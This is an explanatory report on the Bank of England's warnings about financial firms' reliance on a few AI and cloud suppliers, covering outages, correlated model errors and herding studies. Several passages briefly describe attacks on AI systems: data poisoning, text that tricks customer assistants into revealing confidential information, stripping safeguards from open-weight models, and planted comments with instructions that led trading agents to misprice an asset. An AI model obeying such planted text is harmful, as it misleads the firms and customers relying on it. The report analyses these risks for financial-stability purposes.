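# The Bank of England's warning about reliance on a few AI and cloud providers

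## What the Bank of England said in April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned that financial firms might come to rely on the same few suppliers of artificial intelligence, and that a disruption at one of them could then become a problem for the whole financial system. The warning takes up only a few paragraphs of *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank's broader paper on AI in finance. The FPC identifies and acts to reduce risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also part of the Bank, oversees the soundness of individual banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

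The committee worries about systemic risk, the risk that a disruption spreads through the financial system and harms services that households and businesses need, such as payments, loans and insurance. A bank can lose a lot of money without causing this kind of harm.

Financial firms mostly buy foundation models and cloud computing from outside the financial sector. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that customers adapt to many tasks and usually buy as a service. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage in another company's data centres. Developers often deliver foundation models through the cloud, and a bank that builds its own smaller model may still rent the machines that run it.

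### Why careful firms can make a fragile system

The committee distinguishes weaknesses inside a firm from features of the system that make a shock worse. Even if managers and supervisors fix every weakness inside each firm, the system can still be exposed, because no single firm has the information, or much incentive, to account for what all the others are doing.

For example, suppose ten banks each use a different supplier for some essential service, and each supplier fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. Each bank loses the service about once every three years. The chance that all ten lose it on a given day is one in 10^30, so this effectively never happens. Then all ten banks move to the same, better supplier, which fails on only one day in two thousand. Each bank has made a sensible choice, and its own risk records would show only that its risk has halved. But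 all ten banks now lose the service at the same time, about once every five and a half years.

The harm from a failure at a shared provider depends on provider concentration and substitutability. Provider concentration is the degree to which many firms buy a service from the same few suppliers. Substitutability is how quickly and fully a firm can move the service to another supplier or run it another way. Ten banks would face little risk from sharing a supplier if they could all switch within minutes.

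### The four areas of concern

Suppliers are one of four areas that the committee set out in April 2025.

Banks and insurers may hand more of their core financial decisions to AI, such as whom to lend to and what to charge for insurance. Insurers already used AI-based models widely in pricing and underwriting, but the committee judged banks' use of AI in credit risk management to be "still in its infancy". A flaw shared by many lenders could threaten the financial system. If they all build on the same open-source components or data libraries, one unnoticed error could lead them all to misprice loans. This is correlated error, in which many firms make the same mistake at once because they use the same or similar models or data.

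Traders who rely on the same few models or data sets may hold the same positions and sell at the same time. The committee also said that an autonomous trading model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to cause them. It did not think firms were using such models widely yet.

The Bank of England discusses AI service providers under operational risk, the risk that a service stops. The relevant event is a provider outage, in which a failure, attack or shutdown at a supplier stops its service for many customers at once.

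The committee also considered cyber threats. Attackers can use AI to mount larger and more sophisticated attacks, and a firm's own AI gives them new targets. They can corrupt a model's training data, or enter text into a customer-facing model that causes it to reveal confidential information. AI also helps detect malware and money laundering, so the committee called the overall effect uncertain. Outside these four areas, it noted an indirect risk that AI might undermine the business of some companies that have borrowed from banks, making those loans less likely to be repaid.

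Shared models appear in all four areas, but the harm differs. In lending and trading, the model keeps running and gives every firm the same bad answer. In cyber security, it gives attackers a single way into many firms. Only the passage on service providers is about the model stopping. The remedies therefore differ too. A second supplier is a good remedy for an outage, but it doesn't help with mispriced loans if its model has the same flaw.

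### The argument about suppliers, step by step

The committee did not lay out its supplier argument as a list, but it has five steps:

1. Financial firms need outside suppliers for the most powerful models. Developing a recent large language model takes so much capital that only very large scale can justify the investment, so banks buy instead of building. Where they do build, they may still rent cloud computing and buy data from outside aggregators.
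2. Supply may concentrate. The models are costly and complex, and some companies own several layers of the "AI stack", the chain of products that runs from chips and data centres up to finished applications.
3. Rapid migration may not be feasible, so that a firm whose supplier fails cannot simply go elsewhere.
4. Vital services may come to depend on these suppliers. The committee's example is a future in which banks run customer-facing functions on bought-in models, and an outage of one or several key models leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments.
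5. A disruption at a supplier could therefore become systemic, if its effect on the financial system is severe enough.

Some of these steps had stronger evidence than others. Firms already relied on outside suppliers in April 2025, and they now do so for important work. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the latest survey by the Bank and the FCA. The dependence of vital services on AI was much more of a forecast. Firms most often used AI, or planned to use it, to improve internal processes, and the committee described generative AI mainly as a help with writing code and finding information. If a bank loses its coding assistant for a day, its programmers work more slowly but its payments still go through. Fraud detection, the next most common use, is much more closely tied to payments.

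Migration is the least developed part of the Bank of England's warning. The Bank introduced it with the words "especially if" and did not estimate how long a switch would take for any kind of service. Yet much of the argument depends on how long it takes. If a bank can move its work to a rival model in an hour, concentration is mostly a commercial question. But relying on a few suppliers, even ones with excellent records, is a weakness if the move takes months because staff have to rebuild and retest every system around the new model.

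### How conditional the wording is

Almost everything the committee wrote about suppliers described what could happen. It said that reliance on a small number of them "could lead to systemic risks", and it presented the payments example as a "scenario" without estimating how likely it was. It named no AI supplier as a danger. The only technology company it linked to a past disruption was CrowdStrike, a cyber security firm whose flawed update caused a worldwide IT outage in July 2024.

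The committee also did not treat concentration as settled. It weighed the cost of the models and the reach of the companies that make them against the wide availability of open-source models, which a firm can run itself or through any of several hosts. This availability helps protect firms against a provider outage. It does less against correlated error, because everyone using a popular model can have the same blind spot even if they run it on dozens of different hosts. The committee's own example of mispriced credit starts with many firms using the same open-source components.

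The committee proposed monitoring the risks. For risks from service providers, it listed three sources of information: market-share figures, what supervisors learn from firms, and the AI Survey, a regular Bank and FCA survey of AI use in UK finance. It also planned to use a new AI Consortium, a forum for public bodies and industry. If the risks grew, it might add reports of AI-related incidents or exercises that test the whole financial system. It proposed no new rules, but said regulators might have to oversee the market differently if firms came to rely more on the same models or suppliers.

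The case for waiting is that nobody knew how firms would use AI, and a rule based on a wrong prediction would cost money and protect no one. But the committee itself noted that firms use AI as an input to many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the market data and resilience measures that the FPC normally reads. If they don't, the FPC might not see the dependence until an outage, and waiting works only if it can see it sooner.

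Early summaries of the paper kept to its tone. The law firm Linklaters went through the four areas separately and wrote that reliance on outside suppliers "may lead to" some of them becoming critical third parties, the legal category for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Like the committee, it discussed the shared weaknesses of models under core financial decisions, separately from outages. Treasury Today's *Bank of England highlights AI risks* (2025) gave more room to market manipulation and data poisoning. It quoted the committee's line on market concentration but left out the argument about outages. Its one overstatement was that three quarters of "UK firms" were using AI, when the survey covered only financial services.

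### How the assessment changed from 2021 to November 2026

The FPC's concern about reliance on a few suppliers predates the current interest in AI. In 2021 it concluded that the UK would probably need more policy measures against the risks of many financial firms, and the infrastructure they share, such as payment systems, buying services from few suppliers. Parliament responded with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created the regime for critical third parties.

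In March 2024 the FPC published its approach to operational resilience, the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to services. The approach builds on each firm's own resilience with policies for the system as a whole. For critical payments, for example, the FPC has set an "impact tolerance", a limit on how much disruption is acceptable for the system.

The Bank of England's April 2025 paper applied an existing argument to AI. It said that suppliers of data and AI models could become critical third parties as the financial sector used them more. It added that AI might not fit the earlier pattern, because the largest foundation models are unusually complex and some suppliers may be so specialised that the authorities have trouble identifying them.

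In April 2025 the committee had written only about what might happen. Fifteen months later, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of July, it judged that rapid progress in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, had brought "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses. These models had become better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Firms therefore have to patch their systems faster and more often, and each hurried change could itself break something.

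In the April 2025 paper's scenario, an outage could hit banks only after they had come to depend on AI suppliers. In the July 2026 account, even a bank that used no AI would be exposed, because attackers could use AI against the ordinary software that the bank and its suppliers run. This threat made the existing concern about suppliers more urgent, though it had little to do with how many banks shared a language model. The committee asked firms and authorities to check again whether key technology providers were resilient enough, and it stressed the importance of putting the critical third-party regime into operation.

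In a letter of 28 October to the Governor, Andrew Bailey, the Treasury thanked the Financial Policy Committee for its work on AI, "including on operational resilience and market stability" (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026).

The Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) came out on 26 November. By then the committee was also looking at AI agents, systems that take actions on their own to reach a goal. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it warned that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and leave banks and regulators less time to react. That could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner intended, just as it could with careful firms run by human managers. The committee considered the use of agents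 in systemically important functions limited so far, and wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give them. The Bank had also gone beyond surveys by then, and was studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

In 2025 the committee counted open models as a check on concentration. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, the Bank warned in November 2026 that open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, put advanced abilities within reach of malicious actors, who can strip out the safeguards. This creates a conflict for a regulator that wants both to give banks alternatives to a few large suppliers and to limit criminals' access to capable models.

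Much of the November report dealt with the financing of AI. The Bank estimated that the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) listed this with strained energy markets and government debt among the weaknesses that the committee feared could all give way at once. The Bank also said that AI was "deepening interconnections across the system". In the sentence that Morningstar carried, this refers to the growth of the markets that finance AI investment, not to shared suppliers, and the danger is that stress in one market spreads to another. Both concerns apply to the hyperscalers, which borrow on this scale and also rent cloud computing to banks. The risks are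 still separate, because a supplier in financial difficulty can keep its data centres running for a long time and outages also happen at financially healthy suppliers.

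## How an outage at one provider could disrupt many banks

A provider outage can be contained at several points before anyone outside the bank notices. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, such as London or northern Virginia, and a fault often stops one region while the others keep running. For example, a bank that uses a model in the London region to check every outgoing payment for fraud could lose those checks if that region failed.

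The bank's payment system may still work, but the software that releases payments doesn't receive the fraud score it needs. Staff could release the payments unchecked and risk fraud, hold everything until the model comes back, or use simple rules, such as holding only payments above £1,000 to new recipients. If the bank has rehearsed those rules, some customers wait longer than usual, but the disruption doesn't spread further.

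If an outage at a provider continues, payments start to queue, and the trouble can spread to banks whose own systems work. Banks pay each other partly with money they receive the same day. A bank that expects £500 million by noon may have promised £400 million of it to others by two o'clock. If the £500 million doesn't arrive, the bank has to borrow or pay late. It would normally borrow from another bank, but if the same outage has hit half the large banks, many of the usual lenders are short of money for the same reason.

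An outage could also spread disruption by weakening confidence in banks. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, said in a speech to a London banking summit that operational incidents can threaten financial stability beyond their immediate effect on users. A customer who can't see a balance can't tell whether the bank has a technical fault or has run out of money. The Bank of England wrote in July 2026 that severe cyber incidents could weaken confidence in the wider system, especially if nobody could judge their scale as they happened. A shared outage might frighten people less than an isolated one, because if shops, airlines and six banks all go down in the same hour, customers have an obvious explanation unrelated to any bank's finances. That explanation would probably satisfy most people for an afternoon, but far fewer if the outage lasted into a third day.

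### When the provider turns the service off

A service can also stop because its supplier switches it off. The Bank of England's July 2026 report outlined three scenarios for how AI's growing ability to carry out cyber attacks might affect finance, and shared suppliers matter in all three.

In the most favourable scenario, defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers. Even then, firms might come to rely on a few AI developers to find and fix their security flaws, which the Bank called "a new channel of concentration risk".

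In the middle scenario, large firms protect themselves well but some of their smaller suppliers do not. An attacker might compromise a common provider, and every bank that uses it would have to work out whether the attacker had also entered its own systems. A provider might also shut down a shared service as a precaution, or many firms might struggle at the same time to patch and restore connected systems.

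In the worst case, the number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply and attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms at once. Suppliers might then be unable to help all their customers at the same time, and the disruption could reach payments, trading, and the clearing and settlement of trades.

A precautionary shutdown can defeat the most common protection against outages, which is to run a bank's systems in two cloud regions. This protects the bank from a power cut or a flood in one region, but a supplier that suspects an attacker is inside its software may have to stop the service in every region. Restarting also takes longer than after a power cut, when the service is safe to use once the machines are running. Somebody has to establish that the attacker has gone, and each bank has to decide whether it believes the supplier.

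The Bank asked whether the most important systems should have stronger means of recovery. One is to rebuild a system from bare machines in an isolated environment, so that nothing an attacker touched is restored with it. Another is a stand-in facility, a separate and simpler system that provides a minimum level of service. Both would work regardless of which supplier had failed or why, but a bank has to pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

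### Is a shared provider safer than ten separate systems?

Large clouds may well be more reliable than the systems banks run themselves, as people often say in reply to worries about concentration. To see how much this helps, we can again use an example of ten banks, with invented failure rates, and count a day as a joint failure when five or more of them are down.

If ten banks each run their own system, and each system is down on 1% of days independently of the others, the number of banks down on a given day follows a binomial distribution. The chance that exactly five are down is 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of ten. Adding the much smaller chances for six to ten banks gives a chance of about 2.4 in 100 million that at least five are down on the same day. If all ten use one provider, they all go down when it does, so the chance of a joint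 failure is the provider's own failure rate.

| Arrangement | Days each bank is down per year | Chance of a joint failure on a given day | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems, each down on 1% of days | 3.65 | 0.0000024% | Once in about 113,000 years |
| One shared provider, down on 1% of days | 3.65 | 1% | 3 or 4 days a year |
| One shared provider, down on 0.2% of days | 0.73 | 0.2% | Once in about 16 months |

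The reply is right that each bank's average downtime falls to a fifth with the better provider. But a joint failure is still about 83,000 times as likely as with separate systems, and no realistic improvement in reliability would make up that difference.

With separate systems, the ten banks lose a total of 36.5 bank-days a year, nearly always one bank at a time, compared with 7.3 under the better shared provider, when all ten fail at once. The shared provider does less harm overall unless a bank-day lost in a joint failure is more than five times as harmful as one lost alone. It probably isn't in an outage of an hour, because most payments can wait that long. It could easily be if the outage runs past the end of the day, when banks have to settle what they owe each other.

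The figure of 83,000 depends heavily on assuming that separate systems fail independently, which real ones don't. Banks that own their machines still buy the same operating systems and security software. If a flaw in a common product takes down all ten separate systems on one day in 5,000, or about once in 14 years, a joint failure is only about ten times as likely with the shared provider as with separate systems.

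Banks can also use a cloud more safely than the example assumes. If each bank can run in either of two regions, and each region fails independently on 0.2% of days, both fail together on about four days in a million, or once in nearly 700 years. Given the common flaw, the cloud then does better than separate systems on both counts. This is the industry's strongest argument, but it requires banks to pay for the second region and the regions to be independent. A second region also doesn't protect against a precautionary shutdown.

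### The outages of July 2024 and October 2025

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a flawed update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, so some organisations took days to recover. In the UK, the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements stopped publishing for part of the morning, though share trading continued.

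The computers that crashed mostly belonged to CrowdStrike's customers, so this wasn't a cloud outage in the usual sense. Organisations' separate systems failed in the same hour because they had all bought the same product, much like in the example above, where the systems had a common flaw.

On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage that lasted about 15 hours from the first errors to full recovery. It began in northern Virginia, with a fault in the system that translates the name of a widely used database service into a network address. Engineers fixed the fault within about three hours, but other services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of Lloyds Banking Group, had trouble using their accounts.

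A fault in Amazon's Virginia cloud region cut people in Britain off from their banks, which is evidence against the assumption that cloud regions are independent. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions run from Virginia, so a firm can depend on that region even if it runs none of its own systems there.

Neither outage led to a run on a bank or a breakdown in payments between banks, and neither came close to threatening financial stability. Even 15 hours of trouble at one of the largest cloud companies mostly caused inconvenience, which is some evidence that an outage is unlikely to set off the later steps in the chain. It is weaker evidence about a longer outage, or one that an attacker timed to do the most damage. Both outages were also accidents in ordinary software, with no AI model involved.

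AI has led to more patching, which may make accidents like CrowdStrike's more common. According to the Bank of England, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month of 2026, about 20 times its normal rate. If each update is as likely to break something as before, 20 times as many updates would cause 20 times as many breakages.

The authorities have started to rehearse these events. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes an industry-wide simulation that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran in October 2026. The group, in which financial firms and authorities plan for disruptions, simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. In 2027 the Bank will include a scenario about frontier AI in its stress test of cyber and operational resilience, which examines how firms respond to an incident and restore their services.

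### How concentrated the suppliers are

The committee's argument assumes that a few providers dominate supply, that important services depend on them and that firms can't switch quickly. The AI Survey has direct evidence on concentration and dependence but only indirect evidence on how quickly firms could switch, and all of it is self-reported.

Cloud computing is concentrated among a few suppliers. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms listed their three main suppliers of cloud computing, models and data. The top three in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers listed, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. In the 2026 edition, the three largest suppliers had 79% of reported cloud and compute relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

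The rise from 73% to 79% may not mean much. The wording changed between the two editions, and the cloud share had fallen slightly between 2022 and 2024. The 2026 survey had 196 responses, 105 of them complete, and the regulators cautioned against direct comparisons with earlier years. The share of relationships also doesn't show how much work runs through each one. A bank that tests a tool on one cloud and runs its payments on another may report two relationships.

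The top three model providers' share changed much more, rising from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024 as foundation models came into use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* gives more recent figures from a worldwide survey. Of the financial firms surveyed, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of those firms.

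These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so many firms use more than one developer. At least a third of all firms must use both OpenAI and Google. Models therefore look easier to replace than clouds. A firm that already has contracts with two developers can send its questions to the second when the first is down, as long as it knows the second model does the job well enough.

A bank's suppliers may also be less independent of each other than they appear. A bank might buy a customer service tool from one software company and keep a rival's product in reserve, without knowing that both run on the same model in the same cloud. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) points to this kind of dependence on companies behind a bank's direct suppliers. Firms often know little about the systems they buy. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge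 of the AI systems they bought from third parties, compared with 77% for those they built themselves. For the bought systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

### How hard it would be to leave

Wraight reports that 40% of firms in the 2026 survey rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected them to be one within the next one to three years. This supports the committee's assumption about migration only indirectly, because the survey measured how worried firms are, not how long a move would take.

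A firm's exit plan mainly sets out how it would leave a supplier in an orderly way, often over many months. The plan helps if the supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but it helps much less if a cloud region suddenly fails. A bank with a second region ready may cope well with a short outage even if it has no exit plan.

Developers regularly retire old AI models, and a bank that has tested its systems on one of them then has to move to another. The trade association techUK has recommended that firms include terms about the withdrawal of models in their contracts, Business Quarter reports. Retirements usually come with notice, so banks can use them to prepare for a sudden loss. A bank that took nine months to replace a retired model, for example, would know roughly how long it would need in an emergency.

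### How much depends on AI so far

Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. A system is highly material, roughly, if its failure would matter a lot to the firm. However, highly material systems made up only about 7% of reported AI systems in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, according to Wraight. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of all reported systems that were both highly material and supplied by third parties, which fell from about 5.6% to 3.7%.

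Firms reported more highly material systems in 2026 than two years earlier. They seem to have added many minor AI tools and a smaller number of important ones, and to have bought more of the important ones from outside. The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, so a few large firms strongly affect these counts.

The committee's example of an outage that stops payments applies only if AI is part of the payment process. Few firms appear to be handing payments over to AI agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the 2026 survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within the next year, to make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. The most common agents help with office work and coding.

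But payments can depend on AI even when no agent is involved, as in the fraud check at the start of this section. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a third of respondents already used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to within three years. Many of these systems probably aren't foundation models. The most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and works well on tables of transactions. A bank can train such a model itself and run it on modest hardware. An outage at the cloud company hosting the model would still affect it, though one at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't.

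So for now, a cloud failure is much more likely to stop payments at several UK banks than a failure at a model developer. This may change first in customer service. In 2026, 16% of responding firms used AI agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including deployments planned for the following year. If a model outage disabled those agents during a cloud failure or a cyber attack, banks would lose a way to answer worried customers when they most needed it.

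## How shared models could make many firms err together

A correlated error can last for years before anyone notices it. When a cloud region fails, the affected banks know within minutes, but a model that underestimates how many borrowers will default keeps producing estimates as usual, and the bank sees the mistake only when the borrowers stop paying.

A mistake is also harder to spot when many firms share it. Suppose one lender expects 2% of a group of borrowers to default when 4% will. It charges them too little, so borrowers switch to it from its rivals, and its managers may start to wonder what the rivals know. If every lender's model has the same flaw, all the lenders charge about the same and nobody's prices look odd.

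Having many lenders normally gives the system some protection, because one lender's optimism offsets another's pessimism. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that shows how much of this protection survives when errors are correlated. If each of N firms makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two firms' errors is ρ, then:

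variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of firms grows, but the second stays the same however many there are. For example, if each lender's estimate of the default rate is typically wrong by 2 percentage points:

| Number of lenders | Typical error of their average, if errors are independent | Typical error of their average, if the correlation is 0.5 |
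|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 points | 2.00 points |
| 10 | 0.63 points | 1.48 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06 points | 1.41 points |

With correlated errors, going from ten lenders to a thousand barely helps.

### Lending, trading and security

The Bank of England compared its lending scenario to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors together mispriced risk. Banks had bundled mortgages into bonds, and many of the models used for those bonds gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. If a shared AI component caused a similar mistake, several large banks could take losses at once and cut their lending, even to businesses that had done nothing wrong. Firms can make this kind of error without AI, as they did in 2008, but AI would add to the risk if it made the errors more alike or harder to find.

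In trading, firms that use similar models may buy the same assets, often with borrowed money. When the price falls, lenders demand repayment, the firms sell, and the price falls further. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading systems built on large language models, describes how agents might all trigger their stop-losses (standing instructions to sell at a set price) at once. It calls such risks "mechanistically plausible", which means only that they could happen.

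If many banks' customer assistants run on one model, they may also share a security flaw. A trick that extracts confidential information at one bank may then work at all of them, while the assistants go on answering everyone else normally. Once the banks find out, they may have to switch the assistants off, causing an outage.

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, an article of 18 November 2026 by Christian Weistroffer of the European Central Bank (ECB), examined AI adoption among banks and asset managers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the article found that the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks whatever they used it for. For example, a bank might use a model to assess a company for a loan while a fund uses it to research the company's bonds. If the model misreads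 the company's accounts, both could lose money, even though they don't compete with each other.

The ECB article drew on surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and recent research. It called for better data on AI use, because existing surveys define AI differently and cover different groups of firms. These surveys can show how widely firms use AI, but a supervisor would also need to know whether those firms' models make the same mistakes.

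### Why a second supplier may not help

A backup model with the same weakness would misprice the same loans, so a bank would be better protected against lending errors by testing its model on loans from a recession and holding enough capital to cover losses if the model is wrong. Traders can borrow less so that a fall in prices doesn't force them to sell. A bank can also limit the data and actions available to a model, so that an attacker who exploits a security flaw gains little.

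Open-source models free a bank from depending on one vendor, but they make flaws harder to fix. A vendor that hosts a model can correct it for every customer at once, while banks that run their own copies must each learn of the flaw and install the correction. Attackers can study a downloaded copy for as long as they like, but so can outside researchers, who may find the flaw first.

A second supplier helps less the more often its models make the same mistakes as the first supplier's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions, mostly with ten possible answers, the figures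 were 42% and 13%.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would agree more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their errors than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 14 points more than an average pair. A bank that replaces one leading model with another may thus gain less independence than the different brand names suggest.

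Shared mistakes also make a second model less useful as a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even without a hidden flaw or a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model in which two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm that its rival can also use. Both methods make mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer.

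If two firms use the same algorithm to rank job candidates, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm relies on its own staff instead, they may spot a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two can end up with worse hires overall than if both had relied on their staff. Economists call this convergence "algorithmic monoculture".

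A borrower turned down by one bank can apply to another. A second bank with its own method may correct the first bank's mistake, but one using the same model will probably repeat it. Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem in hiring, using real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so not all of the gap is error.

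Theorists disagree about how much harm monoculture does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare a hiring market can lose when firms rely on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In that market, one firm's bad hire doesn't weaken other firms, but banks lend to each other and hold similar assets, so their mistakes can add up in ways that a hiring model leaves out.

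### Do AI traders follow the herd?

The best-known evidence against the herding worry comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee. They used four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to repeat a 2009 laboratory experiment on 32 financial professionals. Traders bought or sold an asset that could turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. Herding meant ignoring the signal and copying the others.

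The professionals followed their own signals in 46% to 51% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, and the models did so in 61% to 97%. The professionals made the same trade regardless of their signal in 12% to 19% of decisions. The models did this in 0% to 9%, and when they did, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

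However, the models also shared a mistake. In one version of the experiment, prices adjusted slowly to earlier trades, so copying earlier traders could be profitable. At one point the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. A model valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 96 or 83 and bought either way. Copying was the most profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but none of the four ever copied. The professionals also missed most of their chances to profit by copying, but took some.

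A firm that trades for profit would want to correct this. When Hansen and Lee (2026) presented the study at a Bank of Finland conference, they included a test in which they told the models how to maximise profit, and the models herded in 47% of decisions. How much AI agents herd therefore depends a great deal on their instructions.

The experiment also gave traders separate private signals, which real firms may not have. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would count as private. If ten firms run the same model on the same public news, they will all sell together even if each ignores the others. Hansen and Lee wrote that this kind of monoculture was not the focus of their work, so their results, though good evidence about copying, are very little evidence about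 shared models.

Other experiments are less reassuring about AI traders. The economist Cars Hommes said in an interview with Financial Investigator (*Cars Hommes*, 2025) that ChatGPT behaved much like human participants in simulated markets, and that AI might make markets less efficient.

### When every trader reads the same false news

Ross and colleagues tested shared behaviour more directly. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that followed the gap between an asset's price and its value. The remaining behaviour was more alike among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. Averaging across any number of models could remove only about half of a single model's variance, which is why the table at the start of this section uses a correlation of 0.5.

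Seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a small effect of coming from the same company, like the one Kim and colleagues found. Most of the models were also small and cheap. But both teams found that better models are more alike, and this result is more convincing because they used very different tasks.

Acting alike isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset, in which language models traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. The result reversed when every model read eight comments claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

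The comments also included instructions for the models to trade on the lower value, so this was closer to an attack than to an ordinary run of bad news. The trading and security routes can combine in this way because someone who can plant text where many trading agents will read it doesn't have to break into any of them. A firm could defend itself by limiting how far its agent may depart from the firm's own valuation, while switching to another developer's model might help much less.

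Similar behaviour can also do damage in a bank run. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all played by the same language model. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but it failed in 77% of simulations across seven models. When depositors could form a coalition and commit to staying, the failure rate fell to 26%.

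The researchers chose finances for the bank that made either outcome possible, so 77% isn't a forecast for real banks. It also doesn't show how much a mixture of models would help. The coalitions' effect is more useful because it suggests that changing withdrawal rules can prevent a run even if every depositor uses the same model.

### Would firms' own data and models keep them apart?

Firms that buy the same model can still add their own data, instructions and controls, and there is some evidence that this matters. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents often reached different decisions under identical market conditions, and their results varied with the data they received and how much they reasoned. Such differences make firms' decisions less correlated, even if some of the differences are random.

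Even banks that train models on their own data can make the same errors. Two banks may train their credit models on separate loan records that cover the same ten years of low unemployment. Those records will contain little data from recessions, so both models are likely to underestimate losses in the next one.

The warning about shared models applies less strongly to trading firms, because they mostly build their own. High-frequency traders and hedge funds told the Bank of England this, and also said that no single technique consistently beat the others. They ran their more advanced models largely within fixed rules and with human involvement. This makes it unlikely that one vendor's mistake would currently move a whole market. But in August 2007, several hedge funds with their own secret models lost heavily in the same week because the models had led them to trade similar shares. The Bank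 likewise warned that firms might converge on similar designs without sharing a supplier.

The Bank also suggested that AI could improve risk management, so that fewer firms with heavy borrowing are unprepared for a sudden fall in prices. The experiments partly support this, since models kept prices closer to true values when their information was sound, but they don't test the claim about borrowing. Hansen and Lee's experiment and the simulation by Ross and colleagues each used a single asset, so neither can show how losses in one market would force firms to sell in another.

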